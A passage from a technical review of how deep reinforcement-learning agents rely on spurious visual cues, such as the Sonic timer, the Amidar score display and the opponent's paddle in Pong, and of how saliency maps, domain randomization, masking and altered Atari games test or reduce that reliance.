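Masking sets $c=0$, so the error becomes $(w_x-1)^2$. The cue can't help here either, but the error no longer depends on $w_c$, so training leaves that weight at its initial value. If the cue is visible when people use the agent, the untrained weight will disturb its actions, which is why an agent trained with a mask should keep the mask.

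In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained networks to locate objects on a table using only simulated images. They used domain randomization, which means varying properties of the simulator that should not affect the answer, such as textures, lights and camera position. They also placed up to ten distracting objects on the table. On real photographs, the average error was 1.3 cm for an object on its own and 1.8 cm with distractors present. For networks trained without distractors, the error was 1.5 cm on single objects but rose to 7.2 cm when distractors appeared. All these networks were object detectors, not agents trained by reward, but a robot used two of them to pick up objects and succeeded in 38 of 40 attempts.

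Randomization requires someone to decide beforehand which properties are irrelevant and to produce the same situation with different values of them. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formally describes an image as depending on a relevant property $x$ and an irrelevant property $e$. If the correct label is independent of $e$, training favors predictions that ignore $e$.

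The scoreboard in Sonic is easy to remove because it always occupies the same part of the screen. The clouds are harder to deal with because any background that scrolls with the character shows how far the character has moved, even if each episode has a new background. The designer would have to move the background independently of the character.

A cue can also predict the agent's actions without depending on the state. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) adds artificial signals to control tasks. These signals depend only on the time since the episode began, but they correlate with the agent's actions because the actions also change over the course of an episode. For an agent without memory, starting the timer at a random value in each episode would largely remove this correlation.

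Weakening the correlation may be enough to stop an agent from relying on the cue, even if some correlation remains. In *Spurious Tool Use*, language model agents largely stopped using shortcuts once the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%. That threshold may not carry over to games, where an agent can have a stronger incentive to use a cue that is easy to read.

Removing the Sonic timer would take away some information the agent can legitimately use, because the bonus for finishing shrinks with time and an episode ends after 4,500 steps. But Nichol and colleagues note that agents may be unable to take advantage of the bonus because it is so far in the future. With their discount of 0.99 per step, a reward 500 steps away, or about 33 seconds, counts for less than 1% of its value.

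The loss can be much larger. *Mask Atari for Deep Reinforcement Learning as POMDP Benchmarks* (2022) lets agents see only a movable window of the screen. In *BeamRider*, a shooting game, enemy ships fire from about 100 pixels away. Shrinking the window from 130 to 100 pixels hid these ships from an agent that was looking at its own ship, and scores fell almost to the level of random play.

A mask that performs well also doesn't prove that the hidden pixels were useless. In *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents trained on six Atari games with masks derived from human play, which left about 16% of the screen visible on average. On a scale where random play is 0 and an agent that sees the whole screen is 1, they scored 1.10, which was not statistically significantly different from 1. Agents trained with the inverted masks,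 which showed only what the original masks hid, still scored 0.68. The hidden parts therefore contained enough information for fairly good play, much as the scoreboard did in Sonic.

### Domain randomization and local feature swapping

Randomization can make learning harder, even when the designer knows exactly what to vary. In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) randomized the background color in *CartPole*. When the colors came from an eighth of the possible range, the agent learned more slowly than one trained with a white background. With half the range, it also performed worse. Its score varied widely from color to color, which suggests that it had learned different policies for different colors. In a car-racing game, an agent trained with all possible colors failed to learn.

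They proposed training on a single background and adding a penalty,

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left\|f_\theta(s)-f_\theta(\phi(s))\right\|^2$$

where $f_\theta$ here stands for the network's internal features and $\phi(s)$ is the same situation in another color. The penalty directly asks for the same features in both versions, whereas randomization only rewards good actions in each. Agents trained this way did consistently well across colors in both games. The method still requires a designer who knows that color is irrelevant.

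Local feature swapping can be used without knowing which cue the agent relies on. Bertoin and Rachelson insert a step after the last convolutional layer, where each position holds a summary of part of the image. During training, the step visits the positions in random order and, with a fixed probability, swaps each one's contents with those of a neighbor. They switch it off for testing. The idea is that a good action usually remains good if objects move slightly, while the swaps will disrupt an agent that has memorized an exact picture.

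They tested the method on Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels, training on 200 levels of each game. In 7 games, it scored higher on new levels than ordinary training and six other methods. It reduced the gap between scores on training levels and new levels by about 30% on average relative to ordinary training, though its scores on new levels were lower in three games. In a separate test on three games, blotting out random blocks of the image, which can remove useful information as easily as artifacts, often made performance worse than ordinary training.

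Agents trained with the full method had sharply focused saliency maps, but so did some agents that generalized worse. A sharply focused map is therefore not a sign that the agent has learned the right rule.

### Distracting backgrounds in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work is on learning automatically which parts of an image to ignore. *MaDi* (2023) trains a second network to dim distracting pixels before the agent sees them, and *DeGuV* (2025) does something similar for robot manipulation. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) separates relevant from irrelevant features inside the network. *VIGOR* (2026) trains on observations with unrelated images blended in, and learns about as quickly as the method it builds on.

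A common test is the Distracting Control Suite, in which simulated bodies perform tasks in front of natural videos, sometimes with changing colors or camera angles. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) reports the highest average return on videos not used in training, and the best result on four of six tasks. One condition the method relies on can fail when the background's motion overlaps with the agent's.

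Ignoring the background may also lower performance somewhat when there are no distractions. *TaskSense* (2026), which learns where to direct its attention, averaged 490 against 397 for the established method DreamerV3 in what appears to be the setting with distractions, but 708 against 777 in the other.

Unlike the Sonic timer, which helped in training, the random videos in most of these tests distract the agent without helping it earn reward. *TaskSense* draws a new background frame at every step, so the background can't track progress. DeGuV learns its mask by minimizing the error in predicted reward, which doesn't push the mask to erase a cue that improves the prediction. Good results on distracting videos thus don't show that a method would have discarded the timer.

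The signals in *Discovering What You Can Control* are closer to the Sonic timer, since some of them rise over an episode much as reward does. The agent's actions have no effect on them, so intervening on the actions can in principle expose them. The same test would reject Sonic's timer, which runs regardless of what the agent does, but not the clouds, because they move whenever the character does.

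## The displayed score in Amidar: testing what a saliency map suggests

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen changed a suspected cue while a trained agent was playing, the kind of test that was missing for the *Sonic* timer. The cue was the displayed score in *Amidar*, an Atari game similar to *Pac-Man* in which the player tries to cover every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. They trained the agent with A2C, an algorithm that trains a policy together with a critic. The saliency maps almost always highlighted the player's sprite, and they often highlighted the score just as strongly.

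The score is a plausible artifact for an agent to rely on because *Amidar* is deterministic, so an agent that repeats a route sees the same scores in the same places. Atrey and colleagues considered that the agent might have learned that a rising score goes with reward, or might have formed something like a lookup table from scores to actions. They then tested the hypothesis that the agent uses the score to guide it around the board and therefore follows similar paths in every game.

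### Four changes to the score

The researchers used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets them set the game's internal state directly. They altered the displayed score in four ways while the agent played:

- Intermittent reset: the score returned to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- Random values: the score jumped to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- Fixed: the score kept a single value from 0 to 200 for the whole game.
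- Decremented: the score started at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 at every step.

For each change, they collected 50 samples of the first 1,000 steps of a game and recorded the accumulated reward and the average saliency in a 25-by-15-pixel box around the score. Their main analysis used object saliency, which covers one object at a time with the background color and measures how much the network's output changes.

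Reward fell by differing amounts, usually because the agent died early, while the saliency of the score stayed close to its course in the unaltered game. The researchers then calculated how the change in reward correlated with the change in saliency:

| Change to the score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | 0.274 | below 0.001 |
| Random values | 0.142 | below 0.001 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | 0.20 |
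| Decremented | 0.119 | below 0.001 |

Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation. The paper's main text calls all but one of them insignificant, but by the p-values in its appendix, shown here, all but one are significant. This discrepancy matters little. The p-values fit a calculation with 1,000 independent data points, but accumulated reward changes little from one step to the next, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. The researchers' handling of early deaths could also create a positive correlation. They carried a dead agent's last reward forward and set its saliency to zero, so a change that kills more agents lowers both averages. The correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02 with perturbation saliency and reached 0.286 with gradient saliency.

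### What unchanged saliency means

The drop in reward is good evidence that the score influences the agent's actions, but weaker evidence that the agent uses the score as a guide. A score of 0 on a half-finished board never occurs in normal play, and the agent may act badly when it sees something unfamiliar. The results of the four changes also don't fit very well with the idea that the agent uses the score to look up its actions in a table. A fixed score would point to the wrong entry nearly all the time, yet the paper singles out the resets and random values as the changes that degraded performance. The hypothesis was also about the agent's paths, while the researchers measured its reward.

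The worked example from the first section shows why saliency can stay the same while performance collapses. With the policy $a=\alpha x+(1-\alpha)c$, $\alpha=0.4$ and a correct action of +1, the output is 1 when the cue is right ($c=1$) but $0.4-0.6=-0.2$, which has the wrong sign, when the cue is wrong ($c=-1$). In both cases, the derivative with respect to $c$ is 0.6, and setting $c$ to 0 changes the output by 0.6. Gradient and perturbation maps would therefore look the same whether the agent succeeds or fails.

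So the similar maps in *Amidar* don't show that the saliency methods malfunctioned. Saliency measures how strongly the output responds to the score at a given moment, not whether that response helps the agent or how much reward the agent would lose if the score were wrong. Atrey and colleagues describe behavior as "underdetermined by salience", and the example supports this even for a method that measures the response perfectly.

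### Choosing what to change

A test like this depends on changing the suspected cue and as little else as possible. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change by what they affect:

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concepts of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the scene |
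| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed too | Teleporting the player |

Saliency methods mostly distort the image, for example by blurring a patch. This is easy to do, but it can produce images the game could never show. If the agent then acts differently, it may have lost information it needed, or it may be reacting to the strange image.

A semantics-preserving change produces another valid game situation, and the researcher can predict the result. For instance, an agent that has learned to aim at gaps in a wall of bricks should also aim at a gap somewhere else. If it doesn't, it has probably learned something more specific.

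In causal modeling, a fat-hand change is one that accidentally alters relevant things besides its target, which makes the result hard to interpret. Teleporting the player in *Amidar* changes both its location and its distance from every enemy, and either could explain a drop in reward. Changing only the displayed score avoids this problem because the player, enemies and board stay where they are.

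Whether a change preserves meaning depends on the hypothesis, as a test in *Breakout* shows. Many researchers believed that *Breakout* agents learn to aim at tunnels through the bricks, partly because saliency maps highlighted the tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. But the paddle was on the right, so the shift also changed the distance between paddle and tunnel. They therefore moved the ball and paddle to the far left as well, and the saliency still depended on the tunnel's position on the screen. The agent may still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them, but the result counts against the claim that it aims at tunnels wherever they are.

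The researchers also tested the impression that *Amidar* enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Perturbation saliency in 1,000 recorded frames seemed to confirm this, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.191 to −0.320 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one still had a statistically significant correlation, and it was weak (−0.126, p = 0.01). Distance therefore probably had little effect on saliency, and most of the original correlation probably came from something that varies with distance in normal play, perhaps location. But the other four enemies had smaller samples in this test, so it could have missed weak effects.

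### How often researchers test their interpretations

Such tests were rare. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behavior. These papers made 46 claims, all of which treated salient areas as what the agent was focusing on. Forty also offered an explanation of the behavior, but only 3 of the 46 had further experimental support.

For one of those three, the researchers looked at more runs of the game, and for the other two they changed the game. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, they placed an extra pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and continued with its usual moves, which suggests it had memorized the route. In *Space Invaders*, they turned a triangular formation of enemy ships upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships.

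One of the untested claims was also about a displayed score. In 2016, Zahavy and colleagues noted that when a *Breakout* agent clears all the bricks, it gets a second screen that differs from the first only in the score. Their saliency maps highlighted the score, which they took to mean that the agent was using it to make its estimates. They suggested training an agent without those pixels but did not do so.

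Some claims were too vague to test at all, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. To avoid this, Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in the same form:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\}\text{ are salient}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{the agent has learned }\{R\}\text{, resulting in }\{\text{behavior } B\}$$

Here $R$ is what the agent has supposedly learned to represent. For *Breakout*, $X$ is the bricks, $R$ is a partly complete tunnel, and $B$ is moving the paddle to send the ball toward it. A researcher can then change the bricks while preserving the tunnel and check whether the saliency and behavior match the claim. Stating a claim in this form requires the researcher to name a behavior that might not occur.

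### Value and choice of action

When a claim fails such a test, either the map was wrong or somebody misread it. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, criticize the *Amidar* approach for this ambiguity and for requiring so much human effort. They instead compared five perturbation methods automatically on 1,000 states from each of four games: *Pac-Man*, *Space Invaders*, *Frostbite* and *Breakout*.

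Their agents used DQN, an algorithm that estimates a Q-value for each action, meaning the future reward to expect after taking it. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. The numbers therefore combine how good the situation is overall with how much better one action is than another. Huber and colleagues isolate the second part by subtracting the average over all actions:

$$A(I,a)=q(I,a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'\in\mathcal{A}}q(I,a')$$

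Suppose an agent's Q-values for three actions are 10, 9 and 8. If hiding the displayed score lowers them to 7, 6 and 5, the agent still picks the same action. If hiding an enemy changes them to 8, 9 and 8, the agent picks a different one. Greydanus and colleagues defined perturbation saliency as half the squared change, summed over all outputs. By that measure, the displayed score has a saliency of 13.5 and the enemy only 2. The map would be brightest on the score, even though hiding it doesn't change the agent's choice.

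SARFA, a method that looks for effects specific to the chosen action, did not highlight the score in any of the *Pac-Man* maps the researchers inspected, while the other methods often did. The score indicates how well a game is going, but under the rules of *Pac-Man*, a player doesn't need it to choose a move. A highlighted score may therefore mean only that the agent uses it to estimate future reward. That explanation is not enough for *Amidar*, where intervening to change the score also changed how well the agent played.

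Huber and colleagues also ran the layer-randomization check described earlier, starting with the output layer. Maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little when the output layer became random, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the agent's decision. The maps became much more sensitive to this randomization when the researchers measured only the change in the chosen action's Q-value.

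To test whether the highlighted pixels matter, they started with a completely hidden image and uncovered about 1.2% of it at a time, beginning with the most salient pixels. If the map is accurate, the output should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. The following averages are for *Pac-Man*, with black as the hiding color. The two columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

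| Saliency map | Value of the chosen action | Advantage over the average action |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (black squares) | 3.08 | 1.23 |
| Blur (Greydanus and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SARFA (black circles) | 0.83 | 1.70 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Occlusion was best for the value and SARFA for the choice of action, while the blur method did only slightly better than a random map. But the ranking also depended on how the researchers hid the pixels. When they used random noise instead of black, the occlusion map's value score fell to 0.54, below the random map's 0.85. Occlusion with gray squares scored 2.98 with noise but only 0.32 with black. No method did well in every version of the test. The test also distorts the image by uncovering only part of it, so it has the same weakness as the maps it evaluates.

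In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) propose checking attribution methods on a system whose workings are completely known. They rebuilt the Atari console in software that reproduces 64 games exactly and also provides gradients. Researchers can then compare an attribution with the console's actual mechanism, though so far the paper has demonstrated this only in a qualitative study of how the joystick affects the screen. A method that works on the console could still fail on an agent's neural network.

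### Cues that nobody suspects

In *Amidar*, the saliency maps at least highlighted something the researchers could test. Adebayo and colleagues examined the case where an analyst doesn't know which cue to look for and has only images without it. They compared saliency maps from classifiers that relied on a planted hospital tag with those from clean classifiers, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. On images without the tag, three of the four attribution methods had average scores between 0.32 and 0.42 across three datasets, and the fourth had scores between 0.64 and 0.75.

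Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot reliably reveal an unknown cue. That seems right for an analyst who looks at one model, but these scores are fairly indirect evidence for it. By their own guideline, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the maps from the two kinds of classifier often did differ. The differences may not have pointed to the tag, though, and an analyst usually has no clean model for comparison.

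A clearer problem is the false alarms noted earlier, where maps highlight a tag that the classifier ignores. For dog pictures with the tag, the gradient maps had an average similarity to an ideal map of the tag alone of 0.71 for classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.76 for classifiers that did not.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps may contain information that people can't see. For each of three artifacts, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained another network to tell from a single heat map which kind of classifier had produced it, and tested it on classifiers that were not used in its training. On pictures of simple shapes, it was right 79.9% of the time for a small square, 83.1% for a stripe and 71.7% for noise over the whole image, where guessing would give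 50%. For pictures that lacked the artifact but belonged to the class it had accompanied in training, accuracy was between 83.7% and 90.1%.

These results show that attribution can contain traces of a cue even when the cue is absent from the picture. But Cardozo and colleagues needed many examples of classifiers known to rely on the same artifact, so someone with a single trained agent and no suspicion about what might be wrong with it could not use this method.

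### Following saliency through training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) responds to the problem of untested stories about a few frames. Its researchers add up saliency by object, track the totals throughout training, and then run experiments on what they find. For an object $o$, they calculate

$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S}R_k(x)\sum_{p\in P_o}R^{(k)}_p(x)$$

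$X$ is a fixed set of 50 labeled inputs. $S$ contains the most relevant neurons of the last hidden layer, enough to account for at least 90% of that layer's relevance to the output. $R_k(x)$ is the relevance of neuron $k$, and $R^{(k)}_p(x)$ is the part of it that LRP traces back to pixel $p$. The last sum is over the object's pixels, $P_o$. The researchers call the result "attention", although it is a form of attribution.

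The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games. In *Breakout*, agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. The researchers then changed the color of the bricks, which matter to the task regardless of their exact color. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. This is better evidence than the profiles alone because it links a difference in saliency to a difference in behavior.

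Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the *Breakout* agents. This is some evidence against the idea that they depend on the score, but the researchers appear to have changed how the display looked and not the number it showed. The *Amidar* experiment changed the number, so it tests more directly whether an agent uses the information in a score.

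The researchers also built a version of *Pong* with a second ball that brought no reward. The agents still directed some attention to it. To see whether this affected their play, the researchers used a test from *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024). In each of its 100 situations, both balls reach the agent's side at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. Agents more often went for the ball that had received more attention, but they sometimes chose the unrewarded one.

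The evidence that agents rely on a redundant sensory channel comes from a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. A screen shows a color, and the agent has to press whichever of four buttons matches it. The agent receives images and proprioception (information about the arm itself, such as joint angles). Because the buttons never move, an agent that has learned where they are can use vision to see the color on the screen and proprioception to find the button. The agents directed more attention to proprioception than to vision.

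The researchers then trained ten agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm and ten with fixed buttons. After 50 million steps, the agents with moving buttons directed significantly more attention to the buttons (p = 0.009, a difference of 1.31 standard deviations). But they also scored far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4. Some of the difference in attention may therefore come from comparing agents that mostly had not mastered their task with agents that had.

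The researchers also don't report how agents trained on fixed buttons performed when the buttons were moved, which would have directly tested whether the agents relied on remembered positions. The result is therefore suggestive, and the researchers say only that the agents' use of proprioception could be overfitting. When they repeated the analysis with gradient saliency, the difference was in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

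The saliency method also affected how important a score display seemed. In the *Pong* experiments, gradient and perturbation methods assigned more saliency to the agent's score than LRP did. The researchers suggest that saliency from the paddle may spill onto the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen, so a bright score in a blurry map may partly reflect an object next to it.

Adding up saliency by object also requires a list of objects. For *Breakout*, the researchers listed the ball, paddle, bricks and score, and used only frames in which all of these were visible and none overlapped. If an agent had relied on something else on the screen, these profiles would not have shown it.

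## The opponent's paddle in Pong and simplified Atari games

In *Pong*, the artifact was the opponent's paddle, which a good player also has reason to watch. The player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the computer opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 10,000 frames of random play. An agent can therefore put its own paddle in roughly the right place by copying the opponent, without looking at the ball.

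Trained agents depended heavily on the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Their attribution maps couldn't show whether they used the paddle for this or for aiming. The maps had looked reassuring because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. These are the right objects to highlight, since a good player needs the ball's position to return it and the opponent's position to aim past it.

### Hiding or freezing the opponent

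Delfosse and colleagues tested their agents in two altered versions of Pong. In NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. In LazyEnemy, the opponent is visible but stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. So while the ball approaches the agent, the opponent's paddle shows only the height at which the opponent hit the ball.

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so the researchers made these versions by changing the console's memory during play. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) explains the method. *Pong* stores the opponent's height in memory cells 21 and 50. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, but overwriting cell 50 has no effect because the game replaces the value at the next step. The researchers' program compares the ball's current and previous positions at every step. If the ball is moving toward the agent, the program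 resets the opponent to the height at which it hit the ball.

The score in *Pong* is the agent's points minus the opponent's, from −21 to 21. Deep agents, which learn from pixels with a convolutional network, averaged 16.4 in the ordinary game and fell to the level of random play in NoEnemy. For LazyEnemy, *HackAtari* reports the scores of similar agents and adds a useful control, agents trained on the variation itself:

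| Player | Ordinary *Pong* | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO agent trained on ordinary *Pong* | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO agent trained on LazyEnemy | – | 18.1 |
| People | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | – | −20.1 |

The score of 18.1 shows that LazyEnemy is no harder to learn than ordinary *Pong*. The agents trained on ordinary *Pong* failed because of what they had learned in that game.

The size of the drop is only a rough guide to how much an agent relies on the paddle. Suppose an agent centers its own paddle at

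$$\alpha\, y_{\text{ball}}+(1-\alpha)\,y_{\text{opponent}}$$

In the ordinary game the two heights are nearly equal, so any $\alpha$ works. In LazyEnemy, if the ball has risen or fallen by $d$ pixels when it arrives, the agent's paddle is off by $(1-\alpha)|d|$. The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so the agent misses when this error exceeds 8 pixels (ignoring the size of the ball). An agent that only copies the opponent ($\alpha=0$) therefore misses whenever the ball has moved vertically by more than 8 pixels. At $\alpha=0.5$ the ball can move up to 16 pixels before the agent misses, and at $\alpha=0.9$ it can move 80, about half the height of the court. An agent could therefore do well in LazyEnemy while still relying partly on the opponent.

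### From objects to a decision tree

Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut by reading the decisions of an agent they had designed to be readable. They call such agents SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A SCoBot chooses its actions as follows:

1. An object extractor lists the objects in the latest frames with their properties, such as type, position, size and color. In the experiments it took these from the game's memory, so it made almost no mistakes.
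2. A fixed set of functions calculates relations from the list, such as an object's speed or the vertical distance between two objects.
3. A decision tree selects the action by comparing one quantity after another with a threshold.

Training a tree directly by reinforcement learning is difficult, so the researchers first trained a small neural network on the relations and then trained the tree to imitate it.

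A person can follow the path through the tree for any situation. In *Skiing*, for example, a SCoBot steered right because its distance from the left flag was more than 15 pixels. In *Pong*, the tree's decision depended mostly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. The researchers suggest that the paddle was the more reliable signal because the ball flickers.

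A tree of this kind can still mislead someone who wants to understand the network it imitates. The tree only has to match the network's actions in situations that come up in play, where the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always level, so it could rely on the position of the paddle even if the network relies on that of the ball. The tree suggested the hypothesis, but only the altered games showed that the deep agents had the same weakness.

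To repair the SCoBots, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects. The pruned agents could play NoEnemy because their input is the same whether or not the opponent is visible. They also scored 17.5 in ordinary *Pong*, compared with 17.2 for unpruned agents, which shows that an agent can win without seeing where the opponent is. It wins by hitting steep shots that the opponent has trouble catching.

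Pruning requires someone to know which object the agent doesn't need. It also removes information that might help the agent aim. Another remedy the researchers describe keeps this information and gives the agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height. Agents trained with this reward did not rely on the opponent either, although they could still see it.

### Simplified games as a test

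Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the same idea beyond the one known shortcut in *Pong*, using an expanded HackAtari that has 224 variations of 33 games. Earlier tests had mostly made games harder, so a lower score might only have reflected the difficulty. Blüml and colleagues instead looked for simplifications, meaning changes that leave people's scores the same or higher.

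Many of the variations remove a danger or hold something still. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy highway, the cars stop. In *Kangaroo*, where a mother kangaroo climbs to her captive joey, the monkeys and falling coconuts disappear. Others are barely noticeable, such as moving the shields in *Space Invaders* by one or three pixels.

The researchers tested eight kinds of agents on 17 games and 32 variations (the count in their results table; the running text gives 30). All eight did significantly worse on the variations overall. SCoBots' performance fell the least, by about 20%.

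To compare games with different scoring, this line of work measures the change relative to random play:

$$\text{change}=\frac{m_{\text{variation}}-m_{\text{original}}}{|m_{\text{original}}|}$$

Here $m$ is the player's score minus the score of random play in the same version of the game. Random play scores about −20.7 in ordinary *Pong*, so the PPO agents in the table above went from 36.7 points above random play there to 7.5 in LazyEnemy, a change of −80%. The people went from 7.0 to 7.9, a change of +13%. By this measure people adapted far better, yet the two groups played LazyEnemy about equally badly.

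Blüml and colleagues recruited players online for a larger human comparison. The analysis covers 128 people, although the paper also gives the number as 134. Each person practiced one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. People improved on the variation in 11 of the 15 games. IMPALA, a deep agent with a more elaborate network than the others, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

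The researchers chose games and variations on which most agents had done worse, so these 15 games are not a representative sample. IMPALA's scores also fell from a very high level, and its average across the full set of variations remained above that of expert human players.

### What the comparison with people rules out

The human scores are good evidence that most of these variations are not simply harder to play. They don't show why the agents failed, and they probably make people look somewhat more adaptable than they are.

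Everyone played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice, which may have raised their scores. In the smaller human study in *HackAtari*, people's average score in *Freeway* rose from 21.7 to 29.3 when all the cars had the same color. A single color should hardly make crossing the road easier, so much of the gain probably came from practice or chance, as some averages in that study were based on only three people. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' policies stayed fixed.

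A simplification can also remove the agent's source of reward. In *Kangaroo*, agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earns more than climbing to the joey. Without monkeys, the PPO agents' scores in *HackAtari* fell from 1,838 to 0, while human scores rose from 2,344 to 12,200. But agents trained without monkeys also scored 0, as did random play, probably because an agent exploring by trial and error almost never reaches the joey and so gets no reward to learn from. The same happened in *Donkey Kong* without barrels. These agents had never learned to reach the goal, so their scores don't show whether they relied on an artifact. Training agents on the variation is therefore an important control, and in *Pong* it gave the opposite result.

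An agent may also fail because its input is unfamiliar. NoEnemy shows a screen that never occurs in ordinary play. LazyEnemy keeps every object's normal appearance but produces combinations of positions that are rare in training, such as a ball near the top and an opponent near the bottom. Atrey and colleagues' changes to the score in *Amidar* also produced unfamiliar input.

An agent can fail just because a game is unfamiliar, even when nobody has removed a cue or changed the task. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games in software that runs on graphics processors. The rebuilt games look and play much like the originals, but the researchers note that small differences in implementation or random numbers prevent agents trained on one version from simply playing the other.

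For *Pong*, the best evidence against this explanation comes from Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. They trained PPO agents on different representations of the same game. Four of these were masks, images in which everything except the objects is blank. All the agents reached a perfect 21 in ordinary *Pong*:

| Agent's input | LazyEnemy | Hidden opponent |
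|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grayscale image | −4.4 | – |
| Objects as they look, background removed | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Each object as a white box | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Boxes shaded by type of object | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| A separate image for each type of object | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| List of object properties | −21.0 | −20.9 |

Hiding the opponent also made the input unfamiliar to the masked agents, but they still won every point. A missing paddle alone therefore doesn't make an agent fail if it has learned to follow the ball. The agent with the list of properties lost nearly every point in both versions, which is consistent with almost complete reliance on the opponent.

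The reason the masks helped is less clear, since the opponent's paddle also appears in the masked images. Blüml and colleagues suggest that a convolutional network that sees only objects can most easily use what happens near its own paddle, where the ball bounces. The differences between masks are uncertain. For the white boxes, the interval around the LazyEnemy score runs from −2 to 20. Still, the agent given an explicit list of objects and relations did worst, which is evidence against the view that an agent needs such a list to avoid the shortcut.

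The score alone can't show whether an agent in LazyEnemy is copying the opponent or is just confused. A more direct test would record where the agent moves. An agent that copies the opponent should go to the height of the frozen paddle, while a confused agent has no particular reason to go there.

*JAXtari* makes such follow-up tests faster, because an agent can train on 100 million steps from pixels in less than an hour on one processor. In the paper's tests on 15 games, PPO agents again did worse on most variations, including simplified ones. But Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change the objective or the best strategy, which makes the scores hard to compare. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, game dynamics and rewards separately.

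### Why agents that see objects still failed

That separation matters for agents whose input consists of objects. In the experiments with masks, such agents coped well when objects changed color but remained vulnerable when the rules or movements changed. In *Freeway*, for instance, their scores dropped significantly when the cars behaved differently. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents depended on predictable motion.

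Masking removes the background, so it can only prevent reliance on artifacts there. It keeps objects such as the opponent in *Pong* and the cars in *Freeway*, and an agent can use their regular behavior as a cue whether it sees them as pixels, boxes or coordinates.

Coordinates can also cause a problem unrelated to artifacts. Most object-centered agents receive each object's position on the screen. In *Asterix*, where the player collects items on several platforms, a cauldron just to the right of the player has different coordinates on each platform, so the agent has to learn the same response separately for each one. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) instead measured positions relative to a chosen object, usually the player. On HackAtari variations, their agent lost 4% of its score, compared with 30% for the same network with screen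 positions. Much of the larger loss probably came from responses the agent had learned only for certain places on the screen.

However, relative positions would not remove the shortcut in *Pong*, because the opponent's position relative to the agent's own paddle is the same distance that the unpruned SCoBot used.

Removing the background can make an agent more dependent on regularities in the game. In *River Raid*, the player flies a jet along a river and must avoid the banks. Agents trained with masks that hid the river scored between 7,939 and 8,160, slightly more than the 7,849 of an agent that saw the full image. The river follows the same course in every game, so the masked agents could infer where the banks were from the visible objects and their own progress. In a variation with a straight river, the agent with the full image still scored 6,689, while the masked agents fell to between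 2,705 and 2,932.

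## Repeatable games, emulator bugs and leaked answers

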